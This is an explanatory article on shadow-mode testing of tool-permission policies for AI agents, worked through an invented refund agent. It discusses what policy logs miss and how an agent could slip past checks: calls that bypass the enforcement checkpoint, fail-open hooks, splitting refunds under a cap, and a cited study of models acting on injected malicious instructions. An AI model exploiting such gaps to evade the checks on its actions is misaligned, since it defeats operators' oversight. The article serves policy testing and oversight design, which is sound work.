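# What shadow-mode testing can and cannot show about changes to an AI agent's tool permissions

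## Tool permissions, and how a policy is run in shadow mode

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. A customer-service agent, for instance, can look up an order, pay a refund and send an email, and the model chooses each step itself. Because these steps have real effects, organisations adopt a tool-access policy, a set of rules enforced outside the model that determine which of the agent's requests go through. A company may later want to cap refunds, withdraw a tool, or require a supervisor's approval for something the agent now does alone, and whoever signs off on the change wants to know beforehand what it will do.

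In shadow mode, an organisation runs the new policy on live traffic and logs its verdicts without applying them, so the agent and its customers carry on as before. Some products call this log-only or observe mode. Under enforcement, the verdicts take effect. Shadow mode is attractive as a first test because it uses real requests and cannot block an honest customer. However, an agent may act differently after a refusal, and a shadow run cannot show this because the new policy's refusals are not applied.

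### The agent loop

Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. (Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, or AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.) One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model receives its context: its instructions, the customer's request, descriptions of the tools, and a record of everything that has happened so far.
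2. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as a refund of $450 on order 12345.
3. An enforcement point between the model and the tools checks the call against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs and its result goes into the model's context. If the policy refuses the call, the context usually receives a refusal message instead.
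5. The model works from the enlarged context and writes the next call, or a closing answer.

An episode is one run of this loop on one task, from the request to the end. AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response* explains that the model decides when it needs a tool, but other software runs the tool and returns the result. A policy can act after the model requests a tool and before the software runs it.

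Brooker argues for putting the control outside the agent rather than in the model's instructions, because the flexibility people want from agents also makes it hard to guarantee anything by constraining what an agent "thinks". Careful prompting raises the success rate, but it is not enough for safety. A deterministic check outside the agent supports much stronger guarantees. If the check limits every refund to the original purchase price, that limit holds whatever text an attacker slips into the prompt.

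The guarantee holds only if everything the agent sends passes through the checkpoint. In the set-up that Brooker describes, network controls block any other route. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a similar checkpoint for 14 agent frameworks and states that it offers no defence against calls that bypass it. Such calls also leave a shadow run's record incomplete, because the log contains no verdict for them.

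### What the enforcement point can do with a call

When a policy allows a call, the tool runs and the episode proceeds. When a policy refuses a call, what the model learns depends on the system. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, AWS's product returns a refusal in the same form as a tool result, but with an error flag and a text, which the model can read, stating that policy did not allow the call. Other designs don't tell the model about the refusal. A proposal for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, distinguishes errors in running a tool, which go back to the model, from protocol errors, which the surrounding application catches. The model has a chance to correct its call only if the error enters its context.

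A policy can also hold a call until somebody approves or rejects it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes software that records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes the same run from that state once somebody has decided. In AEGIS, the agent makes no further calls to tools or to the model during the wait. The software checks for a decision every two seconds, and the reviewer has five minutes to decide. A hold therefore adds a delay and a human judgement that a logged verdict of "hold" does not include.

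Finally, the enforcement point can end the episode. The software kit described in OpenAI's *Guardrails* lets developers either reject an unwanted call with a message or raise an error that halts the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers the same choice through hooks, which are small scripts that users can set to run before a tool does. A hook can block one call and give the model feedback, or it can stop the agent altogether.

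A stopping policy ends the episode when it blocks a call, while a refuse-and-continue policy tells the agent about the block and lets it go on. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input*, written for the data company's coding agent, describes the second design, in which the agent sees the denial message and can adjust its approach. This is useful on a support desk, because the agent can apologise, ask for a missing document or fetch a colleague. It also means that a block can affect the rest of the episode.

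### Shadow mode in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is AWS's platform for building and running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its rule-checking part on 3 March. A gateway intercepts the traffic between agent and tools, and a policy engine checks each request against rules written in Cedar, a language AWS developed for permissions. The engine refuses a call if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it, even when other rules permit it.

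Each policy also has a mode, ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. As AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains, the engine evaluates both kinds of policy on every request, but only ACTIVE policies affect the decision that the gateway enforces. The results from LOG_ONLY policies go into traces, which record individual requests, and into running counts. AWS guarantees that a LOG_ONLY policy does not change the decision a request receives.

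The two most important counts are matches and decision flips. A match means that a LOG_ONLY policy applied to a request, and a flip means that the policy would have changed the outcome had it been ACTIVE. The counts can differ a good deal. If a draft rule forbids a call that an active rule already forbids, the engine records a match but no flip. AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promoting a policy, and takes a sustained zero to mean that the policy will not block current traffic. That zero covers only the calls that reached the gateway during the run. Another count records requests for which the log-only evaluation was incomplete, so that an operator can tell whether low counts reflect the policy or a faulty measurement.

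The engine works out flips for each LOG_ONLY policy separately, against the current ACTIVE policies, so it doesn't show what would happen if a draft replaced one of them. Brooker gives a sample policy that permits a refund agent to pay refunds below $500. If a company adds this policy as a log-only draft while an active policy permits refunds of any size, the draft will never produce a flip, because every refund it would permit already goes through. But if the company then replaced the broad policy with the narrow one, the gateway would start refusing all refunds of $500 or more. To see that effect in shadow mode, the company has to write the limit as a rule that forbids those refunds. A smaller problem is that two draft rules that forbid the same call each produce a flip for it, so the sum of their counts overstates how many calls the pair would block.

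AWS also uses the name LOG_ONLY for a second switch, which sets the mode of the whole engine. A policy's mode affects only that policy, but when the engine is in LOG_ONLY, the gateway ignores all the engine's decisions, including those of ACTIVE policies. This suits a company that has never enforced any rules and wants to observe a first set. A company that confused the two switches while testing an amendment could turn off the rules it already relies on for protection.

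An operator puts a draft into force by changing one field, which takes effect within a few seconds and is just as easy to reverse. The change may also affect what happens when the check itself fails. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that controls access to AI models and spending on them (a companion system governs tools). If the gateway can't evaluate a spending rule, it logs the failure in shadow mode but denies the request under enforcement. In Claude Code, by contrast, a hook that crashes or times out usually lets the tool call proceed by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. An approver should know whether a failed check allows or blocks a request, since an error that is harmless during the shadow run may block customers once the policy is enforced.

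### Where the practice comes from, and what else shares the name

Security engineers were testing policies this way long before AI agents existed. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has a permissive mode that logs the accesses it would have denied but allows them. Content Security Policy, which lets a website restrict what its pages may load, has a report-only mode in which the browser reports violations of a draft policy but still loads the content. Machine-learning teams use a related method, called shadow deployment, when they replace a model. They send a copy of each live request to the new model and record its output, while users still receive the old model's answers.

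The term "shadow testing" has mixed origins, and people now use it for at least three different activities. One is logging verdicts on live traffic, as AgentCore does. PayPal's gateway offers this for pilot programmes, as a setting between "off" and "authoritative", and Sasidharan and colleagues recommend it for new controls in general.

Another is to judge records of past activity offline. PayPal's administrators can do this too, by running a draft spending rule against usage the gateway has already recorded. An analyst can try twenty versions of a rule on the same data in an afternoon. But offline judging can use only what was recorded, so a rule that depends on who the caller was, or on what happened earlier in the session, cannot be applied reliably if the log lacks those fields.

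The remaining activity is to run a second copy of the agent beside the real one, with its effects suppressed. The copy receives the same customer request and the new policy actually refuses its calls, but its refund tool pays nothing and its emails are not sent. The test can therefore record how the copy responds to refusals, which neither kind of logging can do. It is less realistic, though, because somebody has to invent what the disabled tools return, and the customer is talking to the real agent and will never answer the copy's questions.

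Product names add to the confusion. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list a "batch evaluation" that replays past sessions to compare quality scores before and after a change. It is meant to catch regressions in the agent's work, not to count the calls a permission rule would block. Strictly, shadow mode means only logging verdicts on live traffic. When a vendor or colleague reports that a policy "passed shadow testing", it helps to ask which activity they mean, and in particular whether the agent ever received a refusal.

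### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-service agent with three tools, for reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. The current policy allows every call to all three.

The shop's managers propose a new policy that refuses any refund above $100 unless the call includes a valid supervisor's code, which a supervisor gives out after looking at the case. The rules for smaller refunds, order look-ups and emails stay the same. After a refusal, the agent receives a message that refunds above $100 need a code, and it continues the episode, so this is a refuse-and-continue policy. The shop defines harm as paying an unauthorised refund. Refused calls and large refunds that a supervisor has properly approved do not count as harm.

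Exact wording matters even in a rule this small. Under this rule, a refund of exactly $100 needs no code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a similar sample in which the stated limit is "$500 or less" but the condition allows only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

The invented shop checks the supervisor's approval in the simplest way, by making the code an argument of the refund call. The enforcement point then needs only the call and a means of verifying the code. The shop could instead use a rule about what happened earlier in the session, which AgentCore also supports. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that goes through only if a matching approval took place within the previous hour. Such rules can also run in LOG_ONLY mode, but they need more preparation. The agent's software must attach a session identifier to every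 request, and requests without an identifier fail as soon as the engine contains a rule of this kind.

Suppose a customer writes that a $180 lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the order, requests a $180 refund without a code, and emails a confirmation. With the new policy in shadow mode, the shop still pays the refund, and the log marks the refund call as a decision flip. Under enforcement, the agent would have received a refusal while the customer was still waiting for an answer, and the log doesn't record what the agent would have done next.

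## Stating the change, the question and the rule for deciding

The manager who has to approve the shop's new refund rule will probably ask whether it is safe to switch on. That contains four separate questions:

1. What verdict does the new policy give on a recorded call? In the lamp episode it refuses the $180 refund, because the call has no supervisor's code.
2. Would the service have carried out that same call? The payment provider might have rejected the $180 refund anyway, for example because the shop had already refunded the order.
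3. How would harm and task success per episode change? The shop wants to know how often it would still pay an unauthorised refund, and how often customers would get their problem solved.
4. How would the whole deployment change, including users and other agents? Customers might learn to ask for several small refunds, and supervisors might receive so many requests for codes that they stop checking them.

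### Why the answer to one question does not settle the others

A shadow log records the verdicts, but the number of refusals does not measure how much harm was prevented. *POLAR* (2026) presents a system that blocks tool calls when they have no basis in a formal model of the business. In its retail tests, the system blocked 150 attempts by one model to return delivered items. The paper acknowledges that the block log cannot show how many of these blocks were mistakes or how much harm they prevented, because the evaluation had no independent labels for harmful or unauthorised calls.

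Some of the refused calls would have failed anyway. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) gave five small language models tasks that required reading a text containing a malicious instruction. The models made 2,054 requests that went beyond their task. With broad credentials, which allowed any action, the service executed 1,649 of them, and the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions. Hagverdiyev warns against crediting a stricter policy with stopping requests like those 405. The shop could make the same mistake if it counted every decision flip as money saved.

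The effect on whole episodes is harder to establish. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which presents an access-control framework for agents, notes that access control can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but cannot ensure that the agent takes the correct action. After a refusal, the refund agent might get a code from a supervisor or give up on a customer with a fair claim. It might also pay two refunds of $90, both of which the new rule allows.

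Zhang's (2026) critical review of how researchers evaluate agents' tools and reusable skills, *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, cites two results that show how far recorded data can mislead. In one study, a critic model that was very accurate on recorded data cut one agent's performance by 26 percentage points when it was allowed to intervene, but hardly affected another's. In an experiment by Gonuguntla, swapping the model partway through a coding task changed 61–94% of the later actions, and only 3% of the recorded states remained valid. That experiment changed the model, but Zhang argues that the same reasoning applies to any component that affects what the agent does next, as a refusal does.

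Tests of single episodes can also miss effects on the wider deployment. If the shop had a second agent that could issue store credit, customers might turn to it when the refund agent refused them. The refund agent's harm rate would then understate the shop's losses. To notice this, the shop would probably need to run a limited live rollout and monitor both agents and the supervisors.

### Making the question about episodes precise

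Zhang examined 35 studies in detail and concluded that their reported improvements refer to different comparisons, often under the same terminology. As a remedy, the review borrows five items from ICH E9(R1), a guideline for clinical trials. For the refund rule, they could read as follows:

- Population: all customer-service episodes, including those with no refund.
- Treatment: the new policy exactly as the shop will deploy it, with its refusal message, against the current policy.
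- Outcome: whether the shop paid an unauthorised refund, and whether it solved the customer's problem.
- Events along the way: what to do with episodes in which a customer leaves while waiting for a code, or the payment system fails.
- Summary: the difference between the two policies in the share of harmful episodes and the share of successful ones.

The choice of population is easy to get wrong. In an example from Zhang, every run succeeds with probability one half, with or without a tool, but the agent happens to use the tool in exactly the runs that succeed. If an analyst keeps only the runs in which the agent used the tool and compares them with separate runs without it, the success rates are 100% and 50%, so a useless tool appears to add 50 percentage points. The shop could make a similar error if it looked only at episodes in which the agent had received a refusal, because whether the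 agent requests a large refund may depend on how the conversation has gone.

An approver usually needs to know what Zhang calls the total effect, which is the average difference over all tasks between deploying the change as specified and not deploying it. It includes the effects of everything that comes with the policy, such as the wait for a supervisor and the wording of the refusal.

### What kind of change it is

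The evidence an organisation needs also depends on the change itself, so it should first check what the new rules alter. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules over all possible requests. It classifies the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows some requests the other does not. In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule of a photo-sharing site into three to make it easier to read. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a rule that blocks access to private files now also blocks owners from seeing their own private photos.

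For the refund policy, the result should be "less permissive" for refunds and "equivalent" for order look-ups and emails. Any other result would point to a drafting error. This comparison covers requests that never came up during the shadow run, but it cannot show how often any request occurs.

The table sets out five common kinds of change.

| Change | In the refund example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
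| Tighter stopping policy | A refund request above $100 without a code ends the episode | The old log, if it records when any harm happened, plus a value fixed beforehand for a stopped episode |
| Tighter refuse-and-continue policy | The agent receives a refusal message and carries on | The old log for episodes without a decision flip; reruns or live tests for the rest |
| New approval step | The software holds refunds above $100 until a supervisor decides | The same, plus data on how supervisors decide and how long they take |
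| Loosened rule or added tool | The shop later raises the limit to $250, or adds a store-credit tool | Usually new runs, because the old log lacks the newly allowed actions and their results |
| Tool removed from the list the agent sees | The agent no longer sees a refund tool at all | New runs from the first step, because the agent starts from a different context |

A stopping policy is the easiest to assess, because the agent does nothing after the stop. The organisation still has to decide how to count a stopped episode. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for assessing changes to agents from their logs. It counts a stopped episode as a failed task, keeps any harm that occurred before the stop and adds none afterwards. The log cannot confirm the assumption that no harm follows, because a customer whose chat suddenly ends may phone the shop and get the same refund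 from a member of staff.

Whether the change tightens or loosens the rules also matters, because a log can't show what would have followed from calls that were blocked when it was collected. A log collected under loose rules does contain the calls that stricter rules would block. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise collecting logs under the most permissive policy that is still safe.

The result of an approval step depends heavily on the people who approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, although most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. If the shop's supervisors behaved like this, the new step would delay customers and stop few bad refunds.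 The proposed refund rule belongs in the refuse-and-continue row, but the shop also needs data on supervisors' decisions because they hand out the codes.

Removing a tool from the agent's list differs from refusing its calls because removal can affect an episode before the agent would have called the tool. Zhang notes that the names and descriptions in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour even if it never uses the items they describe.

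### Two assumptions behind any inference from old logs

A log describes the current system. Zhao and colleagues set out two assumptions under which it also provides information about the changed one.

They call one of them invariance, meaning that everything the change leaves in place, including the model, the tools and the users, stays as it was during logging. This fails if the model's provider updates the model without changing its name, or if the shop collects its log in October and switches the policy on in late December, when many customers are returning presents.

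The other assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the change. Until the two policies first decide differently, the agent must behave as it would have under the old policy. A developer can easily break this assumption by adding a line to the agent's instructions saying that refunds above $100 need a code. The agent may then steer customers towards smaller refunds without receiving a refusal, and the log contains no episodes of that kind. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, telling the agent about the new rule changed how often the policy stopped it.

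Both assumptions need support from outside the log. The approver can ask the engineers which model version, tools and instructions the shadow run used, and whether anyone plans to change them before the switch. If the developers want to tell the agent about the new rule, that instruction becomes part of the change, and the shop has to test the instruction and the rule together.

### Fixing the decision rule before reading the log

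If the shadow log shows many decision flips, managers can read them as losses the new policy would prevent or as customers it would annoy, depending on whether they like the policy. Zhao and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose its measure of loss or its margin of error to favour approval. Declaring the measure and the decision rule before reading the results guards against this.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a case in which a team did this for a switch from shadow mode to enforcement. The component was an observer, a program that checks an AI agent system's finished output for errors disguised as plausible content. In shadow mode its verdicts appeared only in a report. Once enforced, they would lower quality scores and alert a person. Before reading the shadow data, the team wrote down three criteria, all of which the observer had to meet:

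- It had no unfixed pattern of repeated false alarms.
- It had either caught at least one real problem or stayed silent throughout the shadow period.
- On days without alarms, it made almost no calls to a language model.

A trial run just before the shadow period produced a false alarm about star ratings, which the team fixed the same day. The observer then raised no alarms for 26 days and met the criteria. Before it went into enforcement, the team checked the switch and found that it wasn't connected, so the observer would have stayed in shadow mode indefinitely. They also found that their own tests had been adding invented failures to the observer's records.

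The observer raised no alarms in the 12 enforced days that the team recorded either. Wu had promised in advance to report a quiet period as an absence of evidence, so the paper gives the observer's precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) as undefined. Without that promise, Wu could have presented 12 days without a false alarm as a success. But the criteria were lenient, since an observer that never detected anything could have met all three. In offline tests, the observer caught all six known problems and none of four new ones.

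This was an observability component in a single system, and Wu both built and judged it. The observer reads finished output and blocks nothing, so the agent never has to respond to a refusal. A shadow period with no reported problems was therefore a better guide to the effects of enforcement than it would be for a permission policy. The shop can also write down its criteria first, but it should not treat a log with no reported problems as sufficient for approval.

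For the refund policy, the shop could adopt this rule before anyone opens the log:

- Harm means that the shop pays out more than $100 on one order within an episode without a valid supervisor's code, whether in one payment or several.
- Success means that the customer receives the remedy that the shop's terms provide, or a correct explanation that none is due.
- An episode with an unknown outcome counts as both harmful and unsuccessful.
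- The shop approves the policy if it can conclude, with 95% confidence for each figure, that harm would occur in at most 2% of episodes and success in at least 85%.
- The shop rejects the policy if it can conclude, with the same confidence, that harm would exceed 2% or success would fall below 85%.
- In any other case, the shop names the missing evidence and collects it.

The confidence requirement makes the rule stricter than it may look. In a test of 1,000 independent episodes with the new policy enforced, the shop could accept at most 12 harmful ones. If the true harm rate were 2%, 12 or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time, but 13 or fewer would occur more than 5% of the time. The shop would also need roughly 870 successes. Zhao and colleagues used a rule of the same form in a sandbox experiment, but their harm ceiling of 25% and success floor of 37% would be far too loose for a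 shop.

The clause about missing evidence is likely to matter in practice, because the shadow log doesn't show how episodes with a decision flip would have ended after a refusal. If more than a few per cent of the logged episodes contain a flip, the log alone cannot establish that harm would stay below 2%.

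## What to log, and what the log can settle

After the shop has logged 10,000 episodes with its refund rule in shadow mode, the dashboard shows 900 decision flips. The shop wants to know how many customers the rule would affect and how their cases would end. Both questions are about whole episodes, so the number of flips means little on its own. The analyst has to find the first point in each episode where the new policy would have changed something.

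### Sorting episodes by their first deviation

Zhao and colleagues sort logged episodes into three groups. For each episode, the analyst does the following:

1. Start with the first call and apply both policies to the information recorded for it.
2. Move forward until the two policies decide differently. This call is the first deviation.
3. If the episode ends without a deviation, classify it as agreeing.
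4. If the new policy would end the episode at the deviation, classify it as stopped.
5. If the new policy would refuse the call but let the agent go on, classify it as continuing.

In the lamp episode, both policies allow the order look-up but differ on the $180 refund, so the refund call is the first deviation. Both policies also allow the logged confirmation email, but the agent wrote it after a successful payment, so it is not evidence of what would happen under the new policy.

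The harm rate under the new policy is the sum of three shares of all episodes: harmful agreeing episodes, harmful stopped episodes and harmful continuing episodes.

The analyst can read the outcomes of agreeing episodes under the new policy from the log. The new policy would have made the same decision on every call, so the agent, the tools and the customer would have received the same information at each step. This assumes, as in the previous section, that nothing else changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new rule.

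Even then, the shop can use the log to predict how often something happens, but not to predict that each episode would repeat exactly. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that checks tool calls against a formal policy. In one experiment, they ran each task with and without the guard, from the same starting state and with the model always choosing its most likely next word. Each pair of transcripts should have been identical until the first call that the guard would stop, but only 82.8% of pairs were. One possible reason is that the way a server groups requests can change a model's output, as Zhao and colleagues point out. The shop can expect about the same share of harmful episodes among the agreeing ones, though not necessarily the same episodes.

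When an episode is stopped, the log contains everything up to the stop, and the prediction uses a value the organisation fixed beforehand for the rest. Zhao and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with live runs in three settings. In one, where agents ran shell commands in a sandbox, the predicted rate of harm was 3.9% of episodes and the rate in live runs was 3.0%. All three predictions fell within the researchers' preset margin of three percentage points. That margin is wide for such a low rate, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it is precise.

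The log can't settle how an episode would end if the agent continued after a refusal, because no logged episode contains a refusal. The analyst can set limits on the possible outcomes, but narrowing them usually takes new runs. Long tasks make the problem worse because each additional call is another chance for the policies to differ. In a test with episodes of up to 40 steps, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of episodes in which the policies agreed throughout fell from 77% to 57% as the episodes grew longer.

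Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made the same distinction when they compared safety guards in *SafeMCP*. They ran agents without any guard on 144 tasks, then scored several guards on the recorded runs. They did this only for guards that stop the agent, since such a guard just cuts short a sequence of steps already in the log. They tested two other guards live because those guards change what the agent does next. One makes the agent choose another action, and the other, SafeMCP itself, removes risky tools from the list the agent sees.

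### Reading the refund log

The shop's definition of harm depends on supervisors' codes, which nobody issues during the shadow run, so the shop adds a substitute before opening the log. Supervisors will review every order on which the agent paid more than $100 and decide whether they would have given a code. If they would not have, the episode counts as harmful.

The log then gives these figures:

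| Episodes | Number | Flagged calls | Harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a flagged call | 9,400 | 0 | 50 |
| With at least one flagged call | 600 | 900 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 900 | 200 |

In 50 of the 9,400 agreeing episodes, those without a flagged call, the agent paid several refunds of $100 or less on the same order, and the supervisors would not have approved the total. The new rule allows each of these payments, so the shop should expect this harm to continue at a rate of about 0.5%. Having found this gap through the log, the shop could fix the rule before going any further.

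In all 150 harmful episodes with a flagged call, the harm came after the first flag, because either that flagged call or a later one made the unauthorised payment. In the other 450 flagged episodes, either the supervisors would have approved the payment or the payment provider rejected it.

If the proposed rule were a stopping policy, the log could settle the question of harm. The rule would end 150 harmful episodes before the money went out, leaving 50 among the 10,000. With 95% confidence, the harm rate would be at most about 0.63%, well below the shop's ceiling of 2%. The shop would count the 600 stopped episodes as failures, so to show that success exceeds 85%, it would need roughly 8,560 successes among the other 9,400, which it could also count in the log.

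But the proposed rule lets the agent continue after a refusal, so the 600 flagged episodes would not end there. The expected harm rate is (50 + *x*) / 10,000, where *x* is the number of those 600 that would still end in harm. The log does not record *x*. A manager who subtracts 150 from 200 and reports that the rule prevents 75% of the harm has wrongly assumed that each refusal ends the episode.

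### What a shadow run does well

Shadow mode is still a good way to find mistakes in the policy and in its connection to the tools. In *ZeroGate*, a design study of permission checks for agents, Wang (2026) expects it to reveal missing adapters (the components that reconstruct the agent's final request so that the policy can check it), mapping errors and operational friction.

A mapping error occurs when the policy misreads a field. If the refund tool records amounts in cents and the rule is written for dollars, a $5 refund looks like $500 and the log fills with flags on small refunds. A rule that uses the wrong field name may never flag anything. Both mistakes are harmless in shadow mode, but under enforcement they could block most customers or let every refund through.

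A missing adapter is harder to notice because the calls it should have covered leave no entry in the log. The shop can find them by comparing its log with the payment provider's records. Any agent refund that appears only in the provider's records bypassed the checkpoint. Wang lists several routes to check, including retries, background workers and programs that the agent starts from a command line. These routes may be uncovered even when the main one is covered.

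The log also shows which legitimate requests the policy would refuse. The shop's supervisors can read a sample of the 450 harmless episodes that were flagged and look for patterns, such as a popular $120 product that often arrives broken. They can also estimate the workload. If the agent asked for a code in every flagged episode, there would be about 600 requests per 10,000 episodes.

Shadow runs can also help an organisation choose a threshold for a policy that blocks requests when a classifier scores them as likely to be harmful. AWS recommends starting in shadow mode with a reasonable guess, such as 0.7, and collecting scores over days or weeks of real traffic. An organisation with labelled examples can then calculate the policy's precision (the share of blocked requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that are blocked) at each possible threshold. Without labels,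 it can have people classify samples of requests with high, middle and low scores. Scores alone show how many requests a threshold would block, but not how many of those requests were harmful.

A robotics study gives some idea of how much shadow runs can add to earlier tests. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Some upgrades were sound, and others had deliberate faults. Each upgrade ran first in an isolated sandbox and then in shadow, where it received the same inputs as the active version but did not control the arm. The sandbox caught 60% of the detected regressions, and the shadow runs caught the other 40%. The sandbox missed one type of fault entirely, unstable retries, which appeared only under the timing of the running system.

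The 40% is a poor guide to what the refund shop will find. It comes from five randomised runs in which even the "live" setting was a simulation, and it depends on which faults the researchers planted. The changes they tested were new versions of skills, not new permissions. They also ran the candidate as a second copy beside the active version, so they could observe the candidate's own behaviour, which a log-only run does not allow.

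Wang also states the main limit of shadow deployment, that it cannot demonstrate prevented effects. A flagged call may have had no effect to prevent, as in Hagverdiyev's tests. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 unguarded customer-service episodes through their policy, they found hundreds of calls that broke a rule, but only 33 of these had executed and changed anything. Many of the others were malformed or used tools the agent did not have.

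### What zero decision flips mean

Suppose the shop tests a much looser rule that refuses only refunds above $2,000, and the log shows no flips. AWS's assurance that such a policy will not block current traffic is correct if "current traffic" means the requests in the log, or future requests just like them. Because every episode is an agreeing one, there are also no unseen continuations.

But the shop wants to know about next month's customers, and the log is only a sample. Suppose the policy would affect a share *p* of all episodes. The probability that *n* independent episodes include no affected one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any *p* for which this probability is below 5%. The largest *p* it cannot rule out satisfies

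(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the policy affected none of 3,000 logged episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. If the shop handles 100,000 episodes a month, the policy could affect about 100 of them. That may be acceptable for a refund rule, since the rates of harm and success could each change by at most 0.1 percentage points. A hospital might want a much longer run for a rule that could lock staff out of patient records.

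The *n* in this formula must be the number of independent episodes, but AWS's counter counts requests. If 3,000 episodes contain 15,000 requests, dividing 3 by 15,000 gives 0.02%, a rate per request that would understate the share of customers affected. Episodes can also depend on each other. A single faulty product may produce hundreds of similar complaints in one week, and the shop learns less from these than it would from hundreds of unrelated cases.

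Like any inference from the log, the formula assumes that traffic stays the same. That assumption is especially worrying for fraud, because people who want to exploit the agent may adapt to any rule the shop sets.

A count of zero flips may also come from a broken measurement, such as an incomplete evaluation or a rule that reads the wrong field. The shop can check by sending a test request that the rule should refuse, such as a $2,500 refund on a dummy order, and confirming that a flip appears. If the zero is genuine, the policy would have prevented nothing during the run.

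The same arithmetic applies to labelled samples. If reviewers classify 100 low-scoring requests and find no harmful ones, as many as 3% of the requests in that range could still be harmful, or about 2,700 out of 90,000.

### Where the counts mislead

The 900 flips in the refund log are calls, but the shop's decision rule is about episodes. The flips fall in 600 of the 10,000 episodes, so the policy would affect 6% of episodes, not the 9% that dividing 900 by 10,000 would suggest. The log supports a prediction of 600 refusals under enforcement, one at the first flip in each flagged episode. The other 300 flips came later in those episodes, after the new policy would already have intervened. A policy that ended each episode at the first refusal would have refused exactly 600 calls. Under the proposed rule, the agent might or might not receive more refusals, depending on how it responds to the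 first.

**Quotas.** Rules with a running total cause another problem, because in shadow mode the total includes actions the rule would have blocked. Sasidharan and colleagues describe PayPal's gateway for AI models, which always tracks usage and has a separate switch for enforcement. Suppose the shop tests a cap of $1,000 a day on all the agent's refunds, and the agent has paid $950 when it requests another $80. In shadow mode the shop pays, the total reaches $1,030, and the log flags every later refund that day. Under enforcement the gateway would refuse the $80, the total would stay at $950, and a $20 refund an hour later would go through. The shadow log therefore overcounts refusals by including refunds that enforcement would allow.

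An analyst can recalculate the total by counting only the refunds the cap would have allowed, assuming that refused customers don't return with other requests. The timing of the switch also matters. In PayPal's system, a new spending rule applies to what users have already spent in the current period, so it can block people as soon as an administrator enables it.

When a shadow run tests several drafts at once, separate verdicts can count the same call twice. They also hide how one draft can change the requests that reach another. Suppose the shop also drafts a rule that allows only one refund per order. This rule might produce hardly any flips in the shadow run, because the agent can pay most claims with a single refund. Once the $100 limit is in force, the agent may start splitting large refunds, and the one-refund rule would then refuse the second payment.

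The shop can avoid the double counting by combining its drafts into one candidate and recording one verdict per call. The effect of one rule on the agent's later requests does not appear in any shadow log, so the shop has to look for it in new runs.

**Consent and approval.** Some rules depend on facts that nobody recorded because the old process did not require them. The unguarded runs that Sankar and colleagues replayed had no record of whether customers had confirmed a change to their order or booking. The replay found 13 calls without proper authorisation, which the paper treats as a lower bound because the replay could not check consent. With the guard switched on, missing authorisation became the most common reason for stopping a call, accounting for 572 of 1,702 stops. The 572 covers two sets of runs and includes repeated attempts, so its ratio to the 13 is not meaningful, but it suggests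 that the replay missed a large category.

The shop's supervisor codes are one such fact. Asking supervisors afterwards whether they would have approved a payment is a reasonable substitute, but a supervisor with time to study a finished case may decide differently from one with a customer waiting. It would be better to have supervisors decide some cases during the shadow run, without telling the agent.

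A log that records only whether an episode was harmful can't show whether stopping the agent would have prevented the harm. Suppose the agent pays two unauthorised refunds of $60 on one order and then requests $150 for another. A stopping policy would end the episode at the $150 request, after the harm had happened. If the $150 request came first, the stop would prevent the harm. In a log with one harm flag per episode, the two cases look the same.

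Zhao and colleagues measured how much a record of harm at each step matters for evaluating a stopping policy, using 300 episodes from their shell-command sandbox. With that record, they could certify with 95% confidence that the policy's harm rate was at most 6.4%. Without it, the lowest ceiling they could certify was 15.9%. In a second log, the ceilings were 5.1% with the record and 11.1% without it. Collecting more episodes would not close this gap, because it comes from the missing record.

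That one field could determine whether the shop can approve a stopping policy. Without knowing when the harm occurred, the shop would have to count all 200 harmful episodes as possible harm under the new policy. The 95% upper limit would then be about 2.2%, which is above the 2% ceiling. With the timing, the limit is 0.63%.

The same gap can affect how researchers score guards. In the offline part of Wang and colleagues' comparison, a risky run lowers a guard's safety score only if the guard fails to flag it. The timing of the flag doesn't affect the score, so a guard that flags a run after the damage is done could receive full credit.

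### Which fields to log

A log can leave out some details. Zhao and colleagues prove a general condition, which is that a log may treat two episodes as the same only if both contribute equally to the result. An agreeing episode contributes its logged outcome, and a stopped one contributes the harm and cost before the stop plus the declared value of the stop. In their sandbox, a reduced log with the risk scores, the harm and cost of each step and the final outcome was enough to certify the same ceiling as the full record. A reduced log helps with privacy, since complete transcripts of customer conversations are sensitive and an organisation may want to delete them early.

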